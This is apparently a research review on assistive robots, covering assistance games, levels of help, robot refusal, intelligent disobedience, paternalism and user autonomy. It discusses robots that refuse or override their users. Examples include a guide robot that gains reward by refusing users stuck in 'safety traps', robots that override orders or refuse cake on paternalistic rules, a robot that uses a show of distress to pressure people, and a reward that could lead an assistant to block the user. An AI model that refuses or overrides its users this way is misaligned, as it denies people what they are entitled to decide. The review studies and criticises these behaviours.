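For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cut the computation by an exponential factor by using the fact that the person already has full information. They also dropped the assumption that the person is rational. Even so, the games people studied had fewer than twenty possible goals.

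*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scales assistance games to more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. The game is set in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. A person sees the plan of a house as a transparent overlay and starts to build it. The assistant sees only the blocks and what the person does with them. Both players gain a point for each correct placement or removal and lose one for each mistake.

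PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, learned to do almost nothing. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so the safest policy was not to build. One attempted fix rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, and the best PPO version, which included that fix, built about 7% of the house. In a footnote, Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the person from placing blocks so it could place them itself. Whether the assistant leaves room for the person therefore depends on its sharing a reward with them.

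AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. To choose its actions, it tests possible moves against those predictions using a search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go.

An assistant also needs a simulated person to practise with during training. Models of the person that only maximised reward built much faster than real people and predicted their actions badly. The best model combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five people. Robotic arms that assume their users steer almost efficiently may therefore predict them badly too.

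Laidlaw and colleagues compared the result with two assistants trained the way many language models are. One predicted what the person would do next and, when confident, did it, like autocomplete. The other, called SFT for supervised fine-tuning, received further training to imitate a human expert who played the assistant. They scored as follows with the simulated person.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
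|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| SFT | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built a house alone, with the SFT assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying order. They rated the SFT assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. The SFT assistant was a weak baseline because its examples of good assistance came from only nine sessions, so the comparison between AssistanceZero and building alone is more convincing.

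Participants were impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. When it had built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. Nobody had programmed a rule for this. The assistant gave way because the broken block was evidence that the person wanted the whole wall lower. However, the game has no stop command, and the study didn't test what happens when a person insists on something that the assistant considers very unlikely.

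Computation also limits how much any method can guarantee. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a person and an assistant who play repeatedly, with the assistant seeing only the person's actions. They give the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee: over time, the pair approaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the reward that the best joint strategy would have earned. They also prove that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. This limit applies to the worst case, and helping someone eat dinner is probably easier.

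### Trying it on a physical arm

A robot arm can't practise on its user thousands of times, and work on real arms has mostly focused on inferring open-ended goals. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), 12 people shared control of an arm that had no list of tasks in advance. The arm used a particle filter, which keeps many guesses about the goal and drops those that fit the user's input badly. It inferred goals more accurately than CASPER, an existing system, and spent more time helping relative to the time its language model spent on inference. It couldn't help during the first interaction because its library of skills was empty, so the user had to steer it through the whole task. The study also left out a classifier so that its errors wouldn't affect the comparison, but those errors would affect how well the arm worked in a home.

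Learning one person's habits takes longer than a laboratory visit. *COOPERA* (2025) studies assistance over several days, mostly with people simulated by a language model. When six real people replaced the simulated ones, the assistant did about as well, and sometimes better. The robot was virtual throughout, because putting a physical one in somebody's home for days raises problems of ethics, safety and cost. An arm would need those days in the home to become 99% sure about the potatoes, and researchers have not yet seen what it does when the user then says no.

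## May the robot do more than it was asked, something different, or nothing?

A request leaves more doubt than a diner's "no" about what the robot should do next, because a helper can depart from a request and still be trying to help. Suppose the diner is at home the next day with a robot that can move around the kitchen, and says "Bring me the soup." The robot could also bring a spoon without being asked, use a mug because the bowl is cracked, bring a salad instead because the soup is salty, or do nothing. People who look after each other do all of these things, though their help isn't always appreciated.

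*Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) sorts such departures from a request into levels. Its theory starts with what a person hands over when they ask for something.

### What a request leaves open

A client delegates, in this theory, when they count on somebody else's action as part of their own plan. What they hand over is a task, which pairs an action $\alpha$ with its result $g$:

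$$\tau = (\alpha, g)$$

Anyone who delegates an action also delegates some result of it. They may instead delegate a result without knowing which action will produce it, but they are still delegating at least one action that does.

In closed delegation, the client specifies the action completely, as in "Go to the counter, grip the blue bowl with both hands and carry it to the table." In open delegation, the client names only the result and leaves the steps to the helper. "Bring me the soup" is fairly open, and most requests fall between the extremes. Earlier sections of this report used "executive autonomy" for the freedom that open delegation gives a robot. Falcone and Castelfranchi call that freedom "planning autonomy" and use "executive autonomy" for the closed case, where the helper only carries out the steps.

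A request can also let the robot decide whether to act at all. If a person says "Bring the soup if it's ready," the robot has to decide what counts as ready, whereas "Bring the soup when the timer rings" tells it exactly when to act.

People often leave details open when they delegate because they want to save effort or lack a skill. Falcone and Castelfranchi instead stress that the client doesn't know enough about the situation on the spot. A user in the bedroom can't see that the cat is asleep in the kitchen doorway or that the bowl is too hot to grip, so a plan dictated from the bedroom would fail as soon as the robot met something the user hadn't foreseen. Falcone and Castelfranchi also make the stronger claim that delegating to an autonomous agent always leaves something open, since the agent has to monitor and adjust its own movements. Even the instruction about the blue bowl doesn't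 specify how hard to squeeze it.

The drawback is that a helper who can plan and solve problems is less quick to obey and more likely to produce something the client didn't expect. The robot in the kitchen is useful because it can see things the user can't, and what it sees will sometimes give it a reason to do something other than what the user said.

The client can check the result, leave that to the helper or a third party, or not check it at all. A user who can't get to the kitchen can't look into the pot, so an assistive robot will often both choose the steps and judge whether they worked. This makes its departures from the request harder to notice.

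### Five ways to bring the soup

To help well, Falcone and Castelfranchi argue, the helper has to consider the plan that the request belongs to. The user presumably wants the soup as part of having lunch. They distinguish five levels of help by how the helper treats that plan:

| Level | What the helper does | "Bring me the soup" |
|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Exactly what the client delegated | Carries the bowl of soup to the table |
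| Overhelp | More than that, without changing the client's plan | Brings the soup and a spoon |
| Critical help | Achieves the result by a different action | Finds a crack in the bowl and brings the soup in a mug |
| Critical overhelp | Changes the action and also does more | Brings the soup in a mug, with bread |
| Hyper-critical help | Serves an interest the client didn't take into account, without doing the action or fully achieving the result | Brings a salad because the soup is salty |

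At the first four levels, the user gets the soup they asked for. Overhelp can still be annoying, as when a robot brings bread every day to someone who dislikes it. With hyper-critical help, the robot replaces the user's goal rather than just choosing how to achieve it.

That line is only as clear as the description of the goal. Suppose the soup has gone off and the robot brings a sandwich. This is critical help if the user wanted lunch, but not if they wanted the soup because their sister made it. Almost any request also serves broader goals. The soup is for lunch, lunch is for staying well fed, and staying well fed is for a long and healthy life. A robot that is free to move up this chain can eventually describe the salad as a better way to get what the user "really" wants. To prevent this, the robot has to serve the goal the user had in mind when they spoke, and ask if it can't tell which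 one that was.

The definition of hyper-critical help is usefully restricted to interests that the client *did not take into account*. A user who knows about the salt and wants the soup anyway has taken it into account, so a robot that brings them a salad instead is questioning a decision they have already made.

The definition allows the helper to adopt the client's interests as well as their goals, which is how it covers the salad example. Under Castelfranchi's account of goal adoption, a robot can't adopt the goal of eating less salt from a user who doesn't have that goal. It can decide that less salt would be in the user's interest, but then the goal comes from the robot or its designers.

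Falcone and Castelfranchi expect most of these departures to cause no trouble, since the helper means well and the user usually welcomes some initiative. Conflict can come from poor coordination, as when the robot brings bread while a neighbour is already on the way with some. The robot and the user may also disagree about what an action will achieve, as when the robot thinks a mug is easier to handle but the user knows they can't hold one. Or the user may object that changing the lunch is none of the robot's business, which can be true even if the robot is right about the salt.

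### Acting without being asked

Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish two kinds of initiative. Newman and colleagues would probably class both as proactive. In the first, the client sets the task and the helper decides when to act. If the user asks for soup at lunchtime, for example, the robot can watch the pot and decide when to serve. In the second, the helper acts without any request or goes beyond one, as when the robot brings soup at one o'clock to a user who hasn't mentioned food.

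In that second case nobody has delegated anything, so the robot has to predict the person's goal. If the prediction is wrong, the robot has acted on a goal of its own. If it offers the soup before serving it, the person can decline, and the mistake does much less harm.

Some actions are hard to undo. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) describes Electric Elves, an office system that could reschedule meetings without explicit approval when its users were unavailable. By the time a user objects to the change, several other people may have agreed to it.

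### Conditions for saying no

None of the five levels covers a robot that does nothing. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, list five conditions that a robot should check before it accepts a command:

1. It knows how to do the task.
2. It is physically able to do it.
3. It can do it now, given its other goals.
4. Its social role obliges it to do it.
5. Doing it violates no norm.

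Briggs, Williams and colleagues argue in *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* that the first three are uncontroversial. A robot with a broken gripper should say so instead of trying to carry soup. For the other two, they describe cases where obeying is plainly a fault. One robot follows a random person down the street because that person asked it to, and another fetches a plank for a builder by ripping it off the neighbour's fence.

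Briggs and Scheutz turned role and permission into a rule. For a robot $r$ and a goal $g$,

$$\text{obl}(r, g) \land \neg\,\text{per}(r, \neg g) \Rightarrow \text{goal}(r, g)$$

The robot takes on a goal if it is obliged to achieve it and isn't permitted to leave it undone. In this system, the obligation depends on the rank of the person giving the order. A supervisor can order most things, and an administrator can also order things reserved for that rank. The robot may leave a goal undone whenever an action might harm any agent, including the robot itself.

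They demonstrated this with a Nao, a small humanoid robot, standing near the edge of a table. When a person told it to walk forward, it accepted the goal and switched on its sonar. The sonar detected no table ahead, so the robot refused and gave that as the reason. When the person repeated the order, the robot already believed there was no table ahead, so the safety rule stopped it from accepting the goal at all, and it objected that walking was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it. The robot treated the promise as an exception to the rule, and when it was told to walk again, it walked off the edge.

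The robot accepted the promise without being able to check it. Refusing first was still useful, because the person learned the robot's reason and supplied the fact it was missing. Briggs and colleagues describe "no" as the usual starting point for sorting out misunderstandings between people who work together.

The rule is too blunt for an assistive robot because it makes the robot refuse whenever refusing is permitted, whereas a person who may decline a risky favour can still choose to do it. For example, if a designer adds to the robot's beliefs that hot soup might scald someone, the robot is permitted not to bring hot soup, so it never will, however much the user wants it, unless someone has also written an exception. The demonstrations involved only table edges and obstacles, where this didn't matter.

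A refusal can also put pressure on someone without informing them. In an experiment that Briggs and colleagues recount, people told a Nao to knock down towers of soda cans, including a red one it had just built. The robot protested about the red tower and, if they insisted, showed signs of distress. It complied after three repeated requests. Briggs and colleagues take such studies as evidence that a robot's objections can dissuade people. But unlike a warning that the bowl is cracked, a show of distress mostly makes the user feel bad instead of giving them a reason to change their mind.

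### The guide dog that will not cross

When a guide dog stalls, its handler says "hop up" to make it move on. Trainers teach the dogs to ignore this command when obeying looks dangerous, for instance when a car is coming. Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge*, take this "intelligent disobedience" as a model for assistive robots, and divide it into five steps:

- The robot has *global objectives* that always apply, such as keeping the handler safe.
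- It identifies the *local objective*, which here is the handler's destination.
- It works out the handler's *plan* for getting there, such as which of two nearby crossings they mean to use.
- It checks whether that plan is *consistent* with the global objectives.
- If it isn't, the robot *mediates*, by waiting for the car to pass, say, or by leading the handler to the other crossing.

Mirsky and Stone want the robot to be able to physically hold the handler back, unlike a smart cane that can only warn. They admit this might conflict with any care system's duty to respect its user's autonomy.

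Mirsky's later paper distinguishes intelligent disobedience from the rejection of single commands. A guide robot might be able to take the next turn safely but recognise that the route leads to a crossing the handler can't manage. The problem is then with the plan rather than the command. If the robot suggests a different route at that point, the handler can still reach the destination safely.

This is critical help in Falcone and Castelfranchi's levels, because the handler still gets where they want to go and the robot changes only how they get there. The case is also persuasive because the handler doesn't know about the car and would certainly want to, standing still for ten seconds hardly inconveniences them, and people know before they take a guide dog that it will sometimes refuse.

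The model gets weaker once the global objectives include more than the handler's safety. Mirsky and Stone say that these objectives might include saving battery or collecting data for the robot's own improvement. A robot would go through the same five steps whether it refused a detour because it would run out of battery on the way home, which serves the handler, or because the other street would provide better data, which does not.

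Mirsky's examples of disobedience at different levels of autonomy also differ in whether the system changes the means or the goal. A robot vacuum that stops because a small animal is in its path leaves the owner's goal alone. A grammar checker that corrects a legal document after the user has dismissed the correction overrides the user's explicit decision. At the highest level of autonomy, a farming system replaces the goal it was given by switching the whole farm to a crop outside its original mission.

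Mirsky proposes limits on research into such systems, such as starting with cases where the human and machine have exactly the same objectives. This is a sensible start, but it excludes most of the disputes that would make disobedience controversial. Another proposed safeguard gives the human designers ultimate control, which doesn't help a user who disagrees with them.

### A robot that profits from refusing

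*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models a guide dog's behaviour as a formal game between a leader and a follower. The leader proposes a step, and the follower either obeys, so that the step happens, or disobeys, so that nothing changes. The leader can recognise a step that reaches the goal, but only the follower can tell harmful steps from harmless ones. The leader gains a point for reaching the goal and loses one for being harmed. The follower gains a point for blocking a harmful step and loses one for blocking a harmless one.

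A follower with these rewards correctly obeys harmless steps and blocks harmful ones. But Hornig and Mirsky identify what they call safety traps, sets of situations from which no harmless step leads to the goal or out of the set. For example, a handler might be on a traffic island with unbroken traffic on both sides. Each time the handler proposes stepping off, the robot refuses and gains a point, so it can keep gaining points while the handler remains stuck.

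The follower prefers being in a trap to being at the goal. Even so, Hornig and Mirsky show that the pair reaches the goal if both sides play optimally and a safe route exists. The leader can keep proposing a step that reaches the goal, and the follower loses a point with each refusal until it gives in. This works only if the leader recognises the right step and keeps insisting on it. A real handler who has been refused twice might reasonably conclude that the robot knows best and try something else.

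Hornig and Mirsky see an advantage in giving the follower no reward for reaching the goal, since designers can then build a robot that attends only to safety. But this is also why the robot gains reward from the trap. In an assistance game, where the robot shares the person's reward, a hundred refusals on a traffic island would gain it no reward. If a robot is built only to prevent harm, its reward doesn't depend on whether the user gets to do anything, and for someone who relies on the robot, being kept safe at home all week is also a kind of harm.

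### What people made of a robot that overrode them

*Dynamic Robot Autonomy* (Schermerhorn and Scheutz, 2009) tested whether people would accept a robot that disregarded their orders to achieve a shared goal. Ten students without robotics experience led an imaginary space mission. They searched a room for boxes containing multiplication problems, which stood for rock measurements, while giving spoken orders to a robot that had to find a spot with good reception and transmit the results within four minutes. The robot was a simulation on a large screen, but the students believed they were controlling a real one elsewhere. A person in another room typed in what they said, so that nobody would mistake a misheard order for a refused one.

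Each student did three runs with a robot that always obeyed and three with one that could override them. The second robot gave every goal a priority equal to its importance times its urgency. Obeying orders had an importance of 1,200 and a constant urgency of 0.5, for a priority of 600. Transmitting had an importance of 1,600, and its urgency rose steadily from 0 to 0.46 over the four minutes. Its priority after $t$ seconds was therefore

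$$1600 \times 0.46 \times \frac{t}{240}$$

which passes 600 after about 195 seconds. From then on, the robot would start transmitting whether or not anyone had told it to. It started looking for a good spot after 150 seconds, and if it refused an order, it apologised and explained what it was doing.

| Average per student | Robot that always obeyed | Robot that could override |
|---|---|---|
| Successful transmissions, out of three | 0.8 | 2.6 |
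| Orders given | 79.9 | 54.4 |
| Correct multiplications | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| "Was helpful" (1–9) | 3.4 | 7.3 |
| "Was cooperative" (1–9) | 4.3 | 7.0 |
| "Appeared to disobey my commands" (1–9) | 4.7 | 4.6 |

Nine of the ten students gave orders that the robot refused. Surprisingly, on average they rated it no more disobedient than the robot that followed every order (last row). The differences in transmissions, orders and helpfulness were statistically significant, while those in multiplication and cooperativeness narrowly missed significance.

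The overriding robot also took the initiative by looking for reception and transmitting without being told to, while the other robot waited for orders from someone who was busy doing long multiplication. The experiment didn't test initiative and refusal separately, so the students may have liked the initiative and only tolerated the refusals. The overriding robot's decisions were also always right. Schermerhorn and Scheutz planned to test a robot whose decisions harmed the mission, and they suspected that people might be less accepting of disobedience from a physical robot in the same room.

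The experiment's main limitation for assistive robots is that everyone agreed on the goal. The experimenters had set it and stressed the importance of transmitting the data. A student whose order to stop was ignored at 200 seconds still wanted the data sent. The experiment is decent evidence that people will let a robot override an instruction to serve a goal they hold, but it doesn't show how they would react if the robot had decided that the mission was bad for them.

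### Help that the user doesn't want

That second situation is familiar to many disabled people. In *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics*, Ghosh, Liedo and Riek (2024) define robot-mediated paternalism as a robot's involvement in an action meant to benefit a user who doesn't know the action's objective or doesn't want it. They say "robot-mediated" because a robot has no benevolent intentions of its own, so any assessment of its actions has to include the people who designed it to act that way.

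A person may object to a robot's aim or to how it pursues that aim. A robot might promote healthy eating to someone who never asked for that. Or the person might want to eat better but object to a robot that records their routines and sounds an alert when they slip. In another example, María, who has had a stroke and lives alone, doesn't want the monitoring robot that her worried son offers her. A robotic wheelchair can interfere more directly by overriding where its user wants to go.

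Ghosh and colleagues are most concerned with what they call *ableist* paternalism, which assumes that people need help or supervision just because they are disabled. They accept that someone has to decide for a person who is unconscious, and that carers of people with dementia sometimes have to step in for safety. Most disabled people are in neither situation, but the paper argues that designers who regard disability as a defect to be fixed are likely to build robots that treat disabled people as if they were. The paper presents an argument and a plan for a designers' checklist, but no data on how often robots behave this way.

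Their definition sorts the earlier examples rather well. The guide dog's refusal isn't paternalistic if the handler knows that the dog will refuse dangerous commands and took it partly for that reason. The salad is paternalistic, and so is a bowl of soup that the robot has quietly made with less salt. The user got the soup they asked for, so the change could pass for critical help. An open refusal would at least let them know that there is a disagreement and give them something to argue with.

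A successor paper, *Disability Justice in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), considers paternalism, autonomy and care together. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which is about robots that adapt to their users, cites both works. The term "disability justice" comes from queer disabled people of colour, according to the University of Washington's *Disability Justice* course notes. The performance project Sins Invalid set out ten principles for it, beginning with intersectionality, the idea that the different parts of a person's identity affect them together. If one accepts this principle, a robot's refusal can't be judged in isolation from the rest of the user's life. A refusal that is a small nuisance to someone who usually gets their way is much worse for someone whom doctors and officials have already overruled that week.

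Philosophers of care have looked for a test that separates good care from paternalism. Eva Kittay proposes that care is complete only when the recipient endorses the benefit, explicitly or implicitly. Engster (2026), in *Does Care Need Completing?*, argues that this test fails to separate the two. The salad example suggests one reason to doubt the test, since the user might come to endorse the salad by the end of the meal even though the robot overruled their request for soup.

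### A diabetic user asks for cake

Refusing an action for the sake of the user's goal seems quite different from overruling the goal, but the difference is harder to see when a user with diabetes asks for a slice of cake. Under Mirsky and Stone's five steps, the global objective is the user's safety and the local objective is to eat cake. These conflict, so the robot may refuse. The same reasoning lets it refuse in the car example, so the steps can't be used to tell whether the two refusals are alike.

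A better test is for the robot to tell the user what it knows and see whether they still want the same thing. Nearly everyone who asks to cross the road will change their mind if told that a car is coming. A user who wrongly believes a cake is sugar-free may also change their mind if the robot has read the label and tells them it isn't. In both cases the robot protects the user's own goal by correcting a factual mistake. But if the user knows the cake has sugar in it and wants it anyway because it's their birthday, there is no mistake to correct, and a robot that still refuses is overruling the user's goal.

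A guide dog has to refuse a command because it can't tell its handler that a car is coming, and because there may be no time for a warning. Mirsky and Stone point out that a robot can talk. When the request is for cake, there is also plenty of time, so the robot can nearly always voice its concern instead of refusing.

The robot may also be wrong about the danger. Many people with diabetes eat cake and adjust their insulin. Someone whose blood sugar has dropped too low needs sugar quickly, so a robot with a rule against sweets for diabetics would withhold help in an emergency. Fruit juice works faster than cake, and a robot that suggested juice first would be giving a good kind of critical help. A rule based only on the diagnosis is close to what Ghosh and colleagues call ableist paternalism.

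The test becomes less reliable when the user can't take in what the robot tells them, for example because dementia or very low blood sugar has left them confused. Such a user may stick to the request without having weighed the warning, so the case for stepping in is much stronger.

It is also unclear what the robot should do when a user who has said for months that they want to give up cake asks for some. The robot could argue that refusing serves the user's real goal over a passing wish. *Caring, minimal autonomy, and the limits of liberalism* warns against this argument in medicine, because a patient who chooses against the values they profess may still be exercising autonomy. The robot can fairly remind the user of what they said, but a general remark about eating better is not an instruction to refuse them cake. If the user had explicitly given that instruction, it would deserve some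 weight against the later request.

It isn't always wrong for a robot to overrule a person's goal. A handler might hear a car coming and tell the robot to step out anyway. Most people would still want the robot to refuse, because the harm would be immediate and irreversible. That means approving of paternalism in this case, and it would be more honest to admit that than to claim the robot was only choosing a better route. The same reason doesn't justify refusing one slice of cake to someone who understands their own condition.

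How much a refusal matters also depends on what else the user can do. Someone who can walk to the fridge can get the cake themselves if the robot refuses. For a user who can't, the robot may be the only way to get it, so refusing to fetch the cake controls what they eat as much as taking the plate away would.

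## What is the human autonomy that the robot is meant to preserve?

Human autonomy covers both making a decision and having it take effect. Illness or injury often leaves people able to make decisions but unable to put them into effect. For example, a user who can't get to the fridge may decide to have cake but be unable to get it. A robot can also help with one part of autonomy and harm the other, so a designer who promises to preserve autonomy has to specify which part.

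### Deciding and carrying out the decision

In 1988, writing about the care of older people, Bart Collopy distinguished decisional autonomy, the ability and freedom to make one's own choices without coercion, from executional autonomy, the ability and freedom to carry out those choices oneself. According to an article in Health Care Ethics USA, frail patients who can decide but can't act are among the greatest challenges for health care providers.

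Li (2022), in *Reconceptualizing Autonomy in Elderly Care in the Robot Era*, applies the distinction between decisional and executional autonomy to My Spoon, a feeding robot. The user picks a food with a joystick, and the robot automatically collects it and brings it to their mouth. Li counts this as a gain in executional autonomy because the user no longer relies on a caregiver. The robot may also protect decisional autonomy, since people who can never act on their wishes can lose control over their decisions too.

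The gain is real, but the user still isn't carrying the food. Collopy also distinguishes direct autonomy, which means deciding and acting without an intermediary, from delegated autonomy, which means authorising someone else to do so. This distinction describes the arrangement better, because a My Spoon user delegates the carrying but still chooses what to eat.

A robot that chooses its own actions but takes its goal from the user follows the same division, leaving the decision with the user and taking over part of the execution. How much the user gives up depends on what they could do before. The arm takes over movements that the diner with the spinal cord injury couldn't make anyway, but for someone with a mild tremor, it may take over movements they could have made and might have wanted to make.

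Letting the user set the goals while the robot chooses the actions protects the user only in matters that the robot treats as part of the goal. A caregiver at a nursing home in Suzhou, China, told Li in 2019 about a robot that dealt with urine and faeces. It required people to lie still in a specific position and it rubbed their skin, so the staff ended up doing the job. The residents presumably wanted to be clean, but they also wanted to be able to move, and the robot's way of cleaning them didn't allow that.

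Collopy also distinguished immediate from long-range autonomy, and a robot can increase one while reducing the other. Li gives the example of Buddy, a social robot that lets older people video call their family the moment they feel lonely. The family may then visit less often, which leaves the person with less of the company they wanted, even though they chose to make every call.

### Independence as directing one's help

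The independent living movement, in which disabled people campaign for self-determination and equal opportunities, also separates deciding from doing. Adolf Ratzka, who uses an electric wheelchair, wrote in *Independent Living and Our Organizations* (1997) that independent living means having the same choices and control in everyday life that non-disabled people take for granted. He added that it "does not mean that we want to do everything by ourselves". ILRU's *An American definition of Independent Living* adds the freedom to fail and to learn from failure.

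The movement's main practical tool is personal assistance, in which disabled people direct the work of their own helpers. In *Towards an operational definition of Personal Assistance*, Ratzka (1992) says that the user decides who works, on which tasks, and when, where and how. This includes recruiting, training and, if necessary, firing assistants. Some users need support to do this. The European Network on Independent Living (ENIL) holds that people can choose how much of the management to take on, and can exercise control through supported decision-making.

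Ratzka argues that everybody delegates. People take their cars to a mechanic, and nobody thinks less of a factory owner for employing workers. Yet rehabilitation specialists push disabled people to manage with as little help as possible, and don't teach them how to delegate. Some people spend the whole morning washing and dressing unaided, then have to rest for the other half of the day to regain the strength to go to bed. Ratzka calls this "false independence". In Collopy's terms, these people have kept executional autonomy over washing and dressing but lost decisional autonomy over how they spend the day.

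In *Interdependence in Collaboration with Robots*, Sandry reports a similar contrast from the disability scholar Solveig Reindal. Care professionals tend to measure independence by how much people can do for themselves, while disabled people more often ask whether they can get help when and how they want it. A robot easily does well on the professionals' measure because relying on a machine doesn't count against a person's independence the way relying on another person does. Designers can therefore satisfy that measure without giving the user any say over the help.

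Personal assistance is a good but demanding precedent for a robot with a subordinate goal. Ratzka lists signs of an institution, which can exist even in people's own homes. Users have no alternative to it and can't choose who helps them. They have to adapt their needs to the scheme and follow rules they don't control. Help is available only for certain activities, at certain hours or in certain places.

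A robot arm on the user's own kitchen table could meet most of these conditions. Suppose an insurer pays for only one model, which handles six foods, and the manufacturer has fixed its speed and safety rules. The user can choose potatoes over carrots, but other people have made nearly all the decisions that Ratzka assigns to the user.

### What the arrangement asks of assistants

Human assistants have wishes of their own, which complicates the precedent. For *Metaphors to work by*, Shakespeare, Stockl and Porter interviewed 30 disabled people and 30 personal assistants in England, who variously described their relationships as "paid friends", "staff" and "quasi-family". Tom Shakespeare told Medical Xpress (2017) that a good relationship took emotional work from the disabled person as well as the assistant. In *A qualitative study of trouble in direct payment personal assistance relationships*,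 Porter, Shakespeare and Stockl cite research that found frequent moral dilemmas and conflict in these relationships, even though direct payment makes them look businesslike and largely free of emotion.

*Towards solidarity* (Guldvik, Christensen and Larsson, 2014) examined the arrangement in Scandinavia from the assistants' side. Many assistants liked the work and could fit it around other activities, but the user controlled most of the flexibility. In Norway in 2010, the average user divided 33 hours of assistance a week among about three assistants, and could cut one assistant's hours to hire another. Some assistants in Sweden felt they had to do whatever the user or the user's family wanted, because they could lose the job over something trivial.

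Some researchers describe assistants as the user's arms and legs. Guldvik and colleagues cite a study by Falch that found anger and frustration among assistants whose users treated them like a "robot". Assistants found the work meaningful when they and the user were friends, and also when both kept things purely practical, so impersonal treatment alone wasn't the problem. They were frustrated when only the user was treated as a person.

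Disabled people arguably gain their autonomy at the expense of their assistants' autonomy as workers (Graby, 2018). Guldvik and colleagues propose a trade in which users give up some control over working hours so that assistants have a secure income, and assistants leave control over the tasks to the user.

An actual robot needs no such trade. It has no plans of its own, and its user can keep sending it back for a different spoon without apologising. This may be the best argument for giving a machine the subordinate role. But the user loses whatever they valued in a paid friend, and somebody still has to charge the robot, clean it and cut up the food.

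### Autonomy as something a network makes possible

The relational view of autonomy starts from that remaining dependence on other people. It holds that people develop and exercise autonomy through their relationships and the things around them, rather than having it by themselves and losing it when they need help. A decision to get up at seven takes effect only if the assistant arrives, the hoist works and the wheelchair has charged overnight.

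Vallès-Peris, Barrué and Alenyà (2026) used this view to interpret an experiment with a meal-assistance robot at Parc Sanitari Pere Virgili, a public hospital in Barcelona that specialises in geriatrics and palliative care. Their study is a focused ethnography, based on short, intensive periods of observation. Nine patients aged 52 to 86, all with severe difficulty moving their upper bodies, each ate a snack with the robot on five days. The hospital excluded people with dementia and people in their last days of life.

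The robot, Nyam, was a modified version of a commercial feeding arm called Obi. Three patients used each of three versions:

- The first needed a press of a button to fill the spoon, another to bring it to a fixed position near the mouth, and a third to send it back.
- The second used a camera, filling the spoon when the patient looked at the robot and offering it when they opened their mouth.
- The third added speech and facial expressions on a screen, and could prompt the patient to keep eating.

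Over 45 meals, Nyam reliably moved yogurt from plate to mouth, and no patient coughed, vomited or inhaled food. The researchers noticed no real difference between the versions, although with three patients per version they could have detected only a large one.

Nyam did little else well. Custard fell off the spoon, and rice pudding and jelly didn't work either, so the first patients had to eat skimmed yogurt. Later patients could have ordinary yogurt or a chocolate dessert, always of the same brand. They took at least ten minutes to eat half to three quarters of a pot, and the spoon often couldn't collect the rest. A roboticist spent about 20 minutes, and sometimes 45, calibrating the arm before each snack. On some days more than seven people stood waiting in a small room that the patient shared with someone else.

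One patient, whom the researchers call Miguel, asked for custard and got non-fat yogurt. He was delighted anyway, and made faces at the robot's screen, whose eyes didn't work in the version he used. After the robot finished, the staff brought him his normal snack.

By Collopy's distinction, Nyam gave these patients rather little autonomy. They could control when each spoonful came, which modestly improved their ability to carry out a decision. They couldn't choose the food, the visitors or the length of the session, and could negotiate only whether to sit up or stay in bed. Yet in interviews they rated the robot's effect on their autonomy and well-being very positively.

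Vallès-Peris and colleagues explain this by the social contact around the robot. Grandchildren who didn't usually come to the hospital came to see it. Relatives made video calls, and a hospital director visited a patient who usually spent the day alone. An 86-year-old woman said she would like to continue eating with the robot, "with all these people". An 83-year-old man was pleased that the researchers counted on him to take part. They call the robot's ability to form and strengthen such connections its "capacity for heteronomy". Heteronomy normally means being subject to someone else's law, but here it means being able to relate to others.

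This explains convincingly why the patients enjoyed themselves, but it is less convincing as an account of their autonomy, because a pet would presumably have brought the grandchildren too. The researchers discuss the Hawthorne effect, in which people respond to the attention that a study brings, and argue that it shows why the analysis has to include those relationships. But the study had no comparison group that got the same attention without a robot. The interviews were also hard to interpret. The 86-year-old said that she didn't like the robot, then that it was good, and then that she had liked everything.

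The relational view is more convincing when it concerns what people need in order to decide and act. A 74-year-old patient who couldn't lift a half-full water bottle told the researchers that when someone fed him, he mostly wanted that person to be comfortable. A patient with that worry may hesitate to ask for another spoonful, and a robot could remove the worry. But other people's company doesn't increase someone's autonomy just because it is pleasant. Vallès-Peris and colleagues accept that relationships can constrain self-determination as well as support it, so it still matters whether the patient got the food he wanted.

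### Putting autonomy into a formula

Some engineers have tried to give the robot an estimate of the user's autonomy that it can calculate as it works. Wilson and Tickle-Degnen (2018), in *Towards a Computational Model of Dignity to Guide Autonomous Assistive Robots*, proposed one for a robot that helps an older adult sort pills into a weekly grid. They start from occupational therapy, where a standard manual ranks help in nine levels, from verbal encouragement to doing the whole task. Too much help can make people dependent, and too little can leave them lost. The robot should therefore match its help to the person's need:

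$$\text{autonomy} = \frac{c - |\text{need} - \text{assistance}|}{c}$$

Here $c$ is the largest possible gap between need and assistance, so the score ranges from 0 to 1. After the person misplaces a first pill, the robot might estimate the need at 2 and say only that there seems to be a mistake. If the person hesitates and looks at the robot, the estimate rises to 3, and the robot suggests moving the blue pill placed on Tuesday.

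The separate rule for choosing an action mistakenly omits an absolute value. As printed, it minimises need minus assistance, but the surrounding text makes it clear that the robot should minimise the size of the gap. With a need of 2, complete assistance at level 9 gives −7, which is lower than the 0 from a perfect match, so a robot that followed the printed rule would always take over.

Even with that corrected, the score leaves out a lot. With $c = 10$, it gives these results:

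| Situation | Need | Assistance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot does more than necessary | 6 | 8 | 0.8 |
| The robot does less than necessary | 6 | 4 | 0.8 |
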